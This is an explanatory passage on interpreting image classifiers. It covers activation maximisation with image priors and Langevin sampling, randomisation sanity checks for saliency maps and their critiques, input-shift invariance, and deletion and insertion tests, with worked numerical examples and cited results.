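A weak penalty or none usually leads to a pattern of fine noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows such an image for "bell pepper". The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person cannot recognise anything in it. Most possible arrays of pixel values look nothing like photographs, and training does little to make a classifier give them low scores.

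Researchers therefore add an image prior, a preference for images that resemble photographs. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty is a weak prior, equivalent to assuming that pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution around the average image. Stronger priors penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image between steps, or shift and rotate it at random so that only robust patterns remain. The strongest priors use a generator, a second network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Gradient ascent then changes those numbers instead of the pixels.

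Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, instead describe the image by its Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that add up to it. They credit this with suppressing fine noise. But the Fourier transform is a change of coordinates, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path in pixels or Fourier coefficients unless the method rescales the frequencies. Their printed algorithm does not rescale them, so the improvement may come from its random shifts, rotations and resizing.

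Zhu and Cangelosi generated images for three convolutional networks and one transformer, ViT-B/16, using 1,000 steps in each case. For "ladybug", all four networks produced red-and-black spotted patterns. MobileNet, the smallest, tended to repeat the insect, while the transformer's images were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuse images to attention, but unsuitable settings could produce the same difference, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that different architectures often need different settings for their best results.

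### What a classifier leaves undetermined

Better-looking images do not turn activation maximisation into sampling, because a classifier lacks part of the necessary distribution. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an image x among images of class c:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

A classifier gives the last factor, the probability of the class given the image, but not p(x), which describes how common each image is. It may assign a 99.9% probability of "dog" to an image of noise, even though few pictures of dogs look like noise.

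*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that the logits do not supply this missing information. Adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so every class probability stays the same, but every logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g.

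In the three-unit network, let g(x) = −3x₁ + 5x₂. For the image (2, 1), this gives:

| Quantity | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A and B | 1, −7 | 0, −8 |
| Probability of A | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Gradient map for A | (3, −5) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient map for B | (−1, −5) | (−4, 0) |
| Gradient map for A − B | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

The map for class A becomes blank, even though the two networks assign the same probabilities to every image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this effect on a pretrained VGG19. In the altered network, heatmaps computed from logits highlight the upper left corner for every class, while those computed from probabilities remain unchanged.

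A single logit's gradient correctly describes how this network's logit responds to each pixel, so Srinivas and Fleuret go too far in concluding that it is meaningless on its own. It may reveal little about the prediction, however, which depends only on differences between logits. The derivative of such a difference, or of the log of the class probability, is unaffected by g, though other changes can affect it. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously.

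Because of the same freedom, two classifiers with identical predictions can give different distributions over images when these are derived from the logits. One proposal treats exp(S_c(x)) as the relative probability of image x within class c. The plain gradient map would then be the gradient of log p(x | c), and would show how to change the photograph to make it a more likely picture of the class. Adding g to every logit changes this distribution without changing any prediction, so the highest-scoring image for a class can change too. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty is one such function, since it is the same for every class.

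Srinivas and Fleuret tested the implied distribution of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The distribution assigned higher probability to images with added noise than to the real ones, so sampling from it accurately would not help. They then trained other versions to make the distribution match real images better or worse, generated images from each by gradient ascent, and classified the results with an independently trained network.

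| Training | Accuracy on real test images | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching, which improves the match | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Reversed score matching, which worsens the match | 74.9% | 16.4% |

None of the generated images looked realistic. The versions that generated better images also had gradient maps that looked clearer, which supports the hypothesis that gradient maps resemble objects because the implied distribution partly resembles the data. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why ordinary training would cause such a resemblance.

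### From the most likely image to a random draw

Even if the distribution over images were known, finding its most likely image would not be the same as drawing a sample from it. For example, if each of an image's 150,528 values is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely image is uniform grey, with every value at 0. Yet practically every draw looks like television static and lies at a distance of about 388 from the grey image.

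Langevin sampling turns gradient ascent into random drawing by adding noise at each step:

x_new = x + (η/2) · ∇ log p(x) + noise

The noise is Gaussian with variance η, the step size. The gradient moves the image towards more probable images, and the noise moves it in a random direction. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the images visited are distributed approximately according to p. Without the noise, the procedure climbs to a peak of p and stops.

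For example, in the three-unit network with the penalty included, p(x) is proportional to exp(S_A(x) − ‖x‖²). Without the penalty, the score grows without limit and the probabilities cannot add up to 1. This distribution has peaks at the two images that gradient ascent found. A good sampler would produce images scattered around (2, −2), with a standard deviation of about 0.65 in each pixel, and only about one draw in 400 would come from near the other peak. Gradient ascent finds one peak or the other depending on where it starts, and does not show that one is so much rarer.

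A short Langevin run can be misleading in a similar way. The run must pass through unlikely images to move between the peaks, so one that starts at (1, 2) may stay near the rarer peak for a while. Sampling researchers call this slow mixing, and it is a serious obstacle with images of thousands of pixels.

### Adding a separate image model

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, supply the missing p(x) with a second model and combine it with a classifier:

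x_new = x + ε₁ · ∇ log p(x) + ε₂ · ∇ log p(c | x) + noise

The first term makes the image more realistic, the second makes the classifier more confident in the chosen class, and the noise adds variety. The second term uses the log of the class probability rather than the logit, so adding g to the classifier's logits would have no effect. The log also avoids the very small gradients that the probability itself can have. If the class has a probability of 0.001, the gradient of the probability is 1,000 times smaller than the gradient of its log. The 2019 survey suggests that this may explain why earlier attempts to maximise probabilities produced disappointing images.

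Older methods are special cases of this formula. Setting ε₁ and the noise to zero gives the unconstrained ascent that produces fooling images. A Gaussian p(x) without noise corresponds to ascent with the type of penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate the gradient of log p(x) by training a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from its input. The change from the noisy image to the cleaned one points towards more realistic images. This method modelled photographs poorly when applied directly to pixels, and its sampling moved slowly between different kinds of image. Their better versions search over the inputs to an image generator instead.

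An earlier generator method without a learned prior produced images of "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, that nearly all showed a close-up of one plant on a green background. They resembled the nine training photographs that most activated the class unit, but randomly chosen cardoon photographs were far more varied. The new method produced more varied images at 227 by 227 pixels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

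The procedure is still an approximate sampler. In one version, ε₁ is 0.00001, ε₂ is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.00001. Under the Langevin formula, both gradients would have a weight of 0.00001 and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045. The class term therefore dominates, and the procedure is much closer to maximisation than to sampling from p(x | c).

These images also do not come from the classifier alone. Feichtenhofer and colleagues reject generators because the result reflects the generator and its training data and is not a random sample from the network under study.

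### Classifiers trained to model images

A classifier can supply p(x) itself if training gives it one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, define the joint probability of an image and a class from the logits:

p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Summing over the classes gives p(x), and dividing by p(x) gives back the ordinary softmax. Grathwohl and colleagues describe this as a generative model hidden within every standard classifier. But an ordinary classifier's logits define only one of infinitely many distributions compatible with its predictions, and ordinary training doesn't select that one for its match to real images.

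Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, uses the freedom to add g. It is trained to classify as usual, but training also repeatedly draws images by Langevin sampling, lowers their probability and raises that of real photographs. JEM classified 92.9% of the small images in CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the drop came from removing batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, since the standard network reached 93.6% without it.

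JEM's samples were competitive with those of dedicated image generators on inception score but not on Fréchet inception distance. Its inception score, where higher is better, was 8.76, compared with 8.59 for SNGAN and 8.91 for NCSN. Its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of generated and real images and where lower is better, was 38.4, compared with about 25 for the other two.

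The sampling is also fragile. Grathwohl and colleagues set the step size and the noise separately, which speeds up training but biases the samples. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that the sampling is slow and that using fewer steps makes training diverge. According to *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026), researchers are still looking for other samplers because of this instability. The theoretical guarantees for the most promising candidate rely on the noise shrinking during sampling, but JEM keeps it fixed.

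Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 JEMs whose training ranged from purely classifying images to purely modelling them. They compared the models' attribution maps for ImageNet photographs with maps of where people had clicked to mark informative regions. Agreement was highest when the two kinds of training were mixed. Learning p(x) therefore changes a network's saliency maps as well as its ability to generate images, although a map that agrees with people is not necessarily faithful. For ImageNet, the models worked on the compressed output of a pretrained autoencoder, so turning a sample into a picture would again require a second network.

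Another way to generate images is to use a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Grathwohl and colleagues describe earlier work that used these robust classifiers to generate convincing images, fill in missing regions and change an object's class, through a series of small steps much like Langevin sampling. They suggest this works because robust training, like their own method, uses gradients to create images that strongly activate the network, then adjusts the weights to reduce that effect. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture a similar link but do not test it. Even convincing images may not be properly drawn samples, because robust training does not explicitly control how often each kind of image should appear.

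### How far to trust generated images

Most people generate images to learn what a unit responds to, so accurate sampling matters less to them than whether the visible features come from the network. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 survey that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a feature comes from the prior, the network or both. They find some reassurance in a network trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. The images generated for it also had swapped colours, so the prior had not simply imposed natural ones. This test only checks colour, and a generator could still add realistic shapes that the network ignores.

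The search procedure can also determine what appears in the image. In *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) generated an image for "Madagascar cat" that showed two cats after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500, because adding another cat is an easy way to raise the score. They wanted a single object, so they used the accumulated gradients to set a separate step size for each pixel and let the image grow outwards from its most active region. The saliency map guides this process, but repeated steps to raise the score still produce the image. The number of cats in the final image depends on these choices, so it doesn't show what the network represents as a typical scene.

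Feichtenhofer and colleagues found a similar dependence in a network that recognises actions in video. One unit appeared to detect billiards. The generated motion showed round objects moving in straight lines under a strong preference for slow change, and an explosive movement in several directions without that preference. The researchers' interpretation, that the unit accepts a range of speeds, is plausible, but anyone who had seen only one of the two results would have described the unit differently.

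Generated images are most useful as a source of hypotheses to test on real ones. In an example from the 2019 survey, researchers generated images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds, which suggested that the network had learned to associate branches with birds. To test this, the researchers edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed the association.

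## Testing whether a map changes when the model does

If a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared a trained network's map of an image with the map produced after replacing trained weights with random numbers, and with the map from a network trained on shuffled labels.

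### The procedure

The weight test usually starts at the top of the network and works down, which Adebayo and colleagues call cascading randomisation:

1. Make a map for one photograph and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers.
3. Make the map for the same photograph and class again, and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained layer is left.

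A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others trained, which isolates how much the map depends on each layer.

The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it correctly predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A large network can do this by memorising the images, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If its maps for new images look like those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot explain anything about how images relate to labels.

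The three-unit network from the section on backward rules shows one step of the weight test. Suppose the random numbers 1, −2 and 3 replace class A's output weights of 4, −1 and 2. For the image (2, 1), the gradient map changes from (3, −5) to (−1, −3). The guided map changes from (4, −4) to (1, −1), which is the same picture after normalisation. A draw that gave h₂ a positive weight would have changed the normalised guided map too, so the test needs more than one draw.

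### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues used several measures because none of them matches human perception well. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank their pixels by value. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The result can depend on whether the signs are kept. If four pixels change from 6, −5, 2 and −1 to 6, 5, −2 and −1, the rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values but 0.2 for the signed values.

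The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in maps A and B:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Identical patches score 1. If the patches vary independently, the covariance is 0 and the score is usually close to 0. A fourth measure compares edge directions in the two maps.

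Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive score means two maps have something in common.

These measures can disagree completely. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a small vision transformer and compared the maps for 28 images using cosine similarity and two rank-based measures. The last column gives the share of the map's brightest tenth that stayed in the brightest tenth, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

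| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

After randomisation, the first method's maps were unchanged by cosine similarity but bore no resemblance to the originals by rank correlation. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth, positive maps. For example, (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 although their order is reversed. *qZACH-ViT* concludes that Integrated Gradients depended most clearly on the weights under every measure, but Grad-CAM is closer to chance in the two right-hand columns.

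### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, working from the class scores back to the pixels. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on these smaller networks.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The plain gradient multiplies weights from every layer, so randomising any layer changes it. Grad-CAM uses the lower layers to compute the feature maps and the upper layers to weight them. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than the summary suggests, because on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the methods that failed.

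Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed in the weight test, whichever layers were randomized. For example, a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays produced a guided map virtually indistinguishable from the one it produced with completely random weights. Guided backpropagation fails because it partly redraws the input image, as Nie and colleagues' theory explains, and Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from the guided map. In the label test, the guided maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

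Guided maps are not this stable in every network, since a random first layer blurred the one from VGG-16 in Nie and colleagues' experiment.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In the maps from Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks were randomized, and both SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the image. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers, which gave two similar pictures.

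Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared maps with and without multiplication by the input. Without it, Integrated Gradients maps for an Inception network looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the usual version. They recommend making this comparison, which takes no extra backward passes. For a text classifier, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomised, so results on images may not carry over to other data.

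The dispute about signs began before the published tests. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, reported that random networks give explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly argued in a reply, *A Note about* (2018), that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept. Both sides are right about what they measured. The attribution values depend on the weights, but a heatmap of absolute values hides most of that dependence, so the test result applies to a method together with the way its map is displayed.

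Gupta and Arora changed gradient times input so that the picture also passes the randomisation test. They compute a map for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class gives it the highest positive value or the lowest negative value of all the classes. If the gradients are random and there are 1,000 classes, only about 2 values in 1,000 are kept. As expected, the maps for VGG-19 were almost blank after any layer was randomised. Since chance alone would make the map nearly blank for any random network, passing the test is only weak evidence that the pixels kept in a trained network matter to its output.

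### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph. It uses no network and no training data, so it cannot explain a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps from Inception v3. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps, which also changed least in the tests. Edges often coincide with the object, so a viewer who expects the map to show a bird will mistake a drawing of the bird's outline for an explanation.

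Convolution alone can produce such a drawing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In one dimension, suppose that the filter computes each unit's input from two neighbouring pixels as follows:

z_j = x_j − 0.5·x_(j+1)

For a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, every unit is active except the one at the step from 1 to 3, where z = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Away from the ends of the row, the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if both units that take the pixel as input are active. For the two pixels beside the step, the derivatives are −0.5 and 1. The gradient map is therefore flat except at the edge, even though nobody trained the filter to find edges.

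The example also shows that the plain gradient can act as an edge detector in a network this shallow. A saliency map may resemble an edge map because the network relies on outlines, so the resemblance alone doesn't mean the method has failed. The test is to change the weights and see whether the outlines stay.

### Whether the task decides the result

The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a correct map highlights it, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similarity between the two maps then reveals nothing about the method. They suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where a photograph often contains one centred object. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

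They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map must differ from an outline of everything in the picture:

- Missing halves: they deleted the bottom half of half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete.
- Digits with shapes: they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the shape and another the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy.
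- Pairs of photographs: they joined a small photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso, to one from another group, such as baboon. Only the first group determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 network reached 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation passed the test on all three, and so did the plain gradient where it was tested. For the digits with shapes, the guided map highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. For a pair of photographs that included an espresso, it highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both photographs for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning.

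These experiments refute the claim that guided maps are independent of the weights, but they do little to restore confidence in the maps. Yona and Greenfeld show example pictures without similarity scores, and they don't test whether the map changes with the chosen class. The results also fit the earlier finding that trained convolutional filters determine which parts of the photograph the guided map leaves out, since fine-tuning could have taught those filters to suppress baboons. On the X-rays, the guided map looked the same with and without training, so a doctor could not have used it to tell the trained network from the untrained one.

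### Whether noise passes the test

A low similarity score does not show that a method is good, because random noise also gets one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the covariance between two maps cannot be negative, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. It proves the same for rank correlation. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues had already provided evidence of this problem, since gradient maps had a similarity of almost exactly zero to pure noise.

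This matters for comparisons because gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. If the plain gradient scores lower than guided backpropagation, part of the gap may come from that noise. Binder and colleagues became suspicious of the weight test when they compared it with one that blurs the most salient regions and measures how far the class probability falls. In the blurring test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse in the weight test.

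Adebayo and colleagues normalised each map by its extreme values, which adds further noise to the comparison because those values vary a lot from map to map. Binder and colleagues instead divided each map by the square root of its average squared value, which uses every pixel.

### What remains when only the top layers are random

The cascading test assumes that randomizing a network's top layers makes it a very different model. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a correct map should still keep some of its structure.

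If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them, trained or random, can make the class score depend on it, so a correct map is dark there in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised everything above layer 12, with five different sets of random weights. In LRP maps, the lake and a patch of grass stayed dark, and the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed visible.

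Skip connections also carry information past a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed either, which is correct for a network that still gives similar scores. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues more generally that an explanation can fail a test for staying the same even when the randomised model still makes meaningful predictions.

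Strong activations tend to stay influential as well. Suppose ten activations are at least ten times as large as ten others, and all twenty feed a unit through weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones in at most about 3% of draws. So if the trained lower layers respond strongly to a fish, the fish will probably dominate the random network's output too.

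These arguments apply to the intermediate steps of the cascade and to the test of single layers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* bases much of its comparison between methods on those steps. The arguments don't explain why a map would stay the same when every layer is random, as the guided map did for the X-rays.

The choice of which layers to randomise can change the result, even for a single method. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test on a method that masks parts of a picture and uses no gradients. When layers were randomised cumulatively, from the top or the bottom, the rank correlation with the original map never exceeded 0.30. When only one layer was randomised at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.92.

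### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions of the test. One of them, the smooth version, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the photograph before the comparison, to remove speckle. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that trained early layers no longer pass their output to random ones. With averaging, the similarity scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation barely moved. This supports the suspicion that noise had made the gradient methods look better on the test than they were. But on VGG-16, the largest gap between two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34.

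The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is higher if the values are spread more evenly over the bins:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If a trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If randomisation splits the pixels equally between the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the score is about 1.1. The reasoning is that a random network's map should contain less information and therefore look more disordered.

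This prevents noise that was already in the map before randomisation from improving a method's score, but it ignores where the values are. If randomisation moved all the brightness from the dog to the sky, each bin would hold the same number of pixels as before, and the score would be 0, the same as for a map that hadn't changed.

Under the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. No method was best on every network and dataset, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP ranked below purely random maps. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are by checking whether their scores stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. All three versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so rankings of methods based on these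 tests deserve little weight.

### What a pass or a failure justifies

Binder and colleagues agree that a map should respond to the weights, but recommend using the test only to check whether it responds at all. All the methods Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, meet this weak standard.

Passing the test therefore shows only that something in the map depends on the weights. It does not show that the bright pixels matter to the prediction, and a method with a lower similarity score is not necessarily better. Yona and Greenfeld think the requirement may be too weak to separate the existing methods at all.

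Failing the test can justify a stronger conclusion than passing it. If the map looks the same after randomising all the network's weights, nobody can use that kind of map on that kind of image to debug the network or find out what it has learned. This conclusion doesn't extend to every task, as the pairs of photographs show, and it doesn't follow from randomising only a few top layers.

A control makes either result easier to interpret. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, randomised the weights with five different seeds. It compared the random models' maps with the trained model's and with one another. The random models' maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained model's. A method that returned pure noise could not have produced this result, because its maps would be equally dissimilar in both comparisons. *GNN-VIEW* also compares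 every map with the input, which shows whether a method mostly copies the input.

A related check keeps the weights fixed and changes the target class. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies this check to satellite images by measuring the SSIM between the maps for two classes. According to the paper, one dominant class can make the maps look alike in images with several labels.

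### Whether the map holds still when the function does

The opposite requirement is that a map should not change if the network's behaviour does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested it with a change that makes no difference to the predictions. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

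w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every unit then receives the same value as before. The two networks have the same weights, give the same scores for corresponding images, and have the same derivatives. The only difference is whether black and white are coded as, say, 0 and 1 or −1 and 0, which is an arbitrary choice by whoever prepares the data.

Subtracting 1 from each pixel turns the image (2, 1) into (1, 0). In the three-unit network, a bias of 2 on h₂ cancels the shift, and the other two units need no bias because each one's weights add up to zero. The table gives the maps for class A.

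| Method | Map before the shift | Map after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, −5) | (3, −5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −5) | (3, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (6, −5) | (3, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (6, −5) | (6, −5) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with three layers of 1,024 units, trained to 98.3% accuracy on MNIST. LRP maps changed as well, because LRP also measures contributions from zero. SmoothGrad maps changed whenever the maps they averaged did.

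With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients changes because zero stands for a different colour after the shift. Zero is black in both networks at first, then becomes white in the MNIST network, whose pixel values now run from −1 to 0, and mid-grey in the three-unit network, whose values now run from −1 to 1. So the fourth row compares the same photograph with two different baselines. If the baseline is black both before and after the shift, the difference between image and baseline stays the same. If the shift varies from pixel to pixel, as when software subtracts an average image, the baseline must shift in the same way. Defining the baseline as a picture instead of a set of numbers fixes the problem for Integrated Gradients, though Kindermans and colleagues treat the changes as a sign of unreliability. Gradient times input has no baseline, so its map always depends on which colour is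 zero.

A method that ignores the network can easily pass this test. An edge detector passes because adding a constant to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged. Guided backpropagation also passes. Pure noise passes the weight test but fails this one, because the map differs each time. A method should therefore have to pass both tests. Even then, someone can alter a map without changing the prediction, so a convincing map from someone with an interest in the result needs an independent check.

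## Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model

A map can change with the weights, as the randomisation test requires, and still highlight pixels that could be removed without changing the network's score. Checking whether the highlighted pixels matter requires altering the image and running the network again. Many published metrics instead measure how well the highlighted area overlaps the object that a person would mark.

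### Overlap with the object and effect on the output

Suppose a classifier detects boats mainly from the water around them. Divide a photograph into four regions of equal size, and let the probability of "boat" be:

p = 0.1 + 0.6·(water) + 0.2·(boat)

Each region counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is covered. The other two regions, shore and sky, have no effect. When every region is visible, p is 0.9.

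Covering the boat lowers the probability only to 0.7, while covering the water lowers it to 0.3, so the correct map is brightest on the water. That map would score poorly against a person's outline of the boat, while a map that highlighted exactly the boat would score perfectly. Draelos and Carin raised the same objection with their example of trains and tracks.

A method that explains little can also score high on overlap. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) quotes pointing-game results for VGG-16 in which the deconvnet's brightest point lay on the right object for 75.5% of the targets in PASCAL VOC. Yet the deconvnet's maps barely change with the chosen class. The figure was 38.6% on MSCOCO, whose photographs are more crowded. Other methods also did worse on MSCOCO, but a method that finds whatever stands out will do best on pictures with one prominent object.

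A heatmap can outline an object perfectly and still not explain the model's prediction. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a heatmap that covers a handwritten 3 evenly. It does not explain why the network chose 3 over 8, because part of the evidence is the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes.

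### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test measures effect:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least salient.
2. Replace the first few with a fixed value, such as black, run the network and record the probability of the chosen class.
3. Replace the next few and repeat until none of the original picture is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

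The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. The table shows the results of both tests on the boat classifier, with one region changed per step.

| Order of regions | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, boat, shore, sky | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |
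| Boat, shore, sky, water | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Average of all orders | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 |

Each step covers a quarter of the picture, so the first deletion area is 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.25. The second order comes from a map that overlaps perfectly with the boat but misses the water. This order does worse than chance on both tests.

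The two tests can disagree. Suppose another network gives "boat" a probability of 0.9 if either the boat or the water is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Both orders have an insertion area of 0.8, because the first region inserted is enough to raise the probability to 0.9. The deletion area is 0.4 for the first order and 0.8 for the second, because only the first removes both the boat and the water early.

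Insertion and deletion scores also disagree in practice. In the ImageNet results of *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score, at 0.50, while Integrated Gradients had 0.27. On deletion, Integrated Gradients did better, at 0.029 against RISE's 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this happens because sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion by restoring useful secondary detail sooner. Sakib and colleagues also found that broad maps scored better when they tested insertion on segmentation models.

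*Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) both prefer deletion, because its early steps stay close to the real photograph. The second paper also compared insertion scores with those of a random map. Gradient times input scored below the random map in three of four comparisons, while the deconvnet scored above it in all four. Since the deconvnet's maps barely depend on the class, a method can probably score well on insertion by finding the main object.

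Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two tests in this form together with RISE, a method that covers random parts of a picture thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the model gives when that mask is applied. With ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The tests somewhat favor RISE, because it also builds its maps by measuring the class probability on partly covered pictures.

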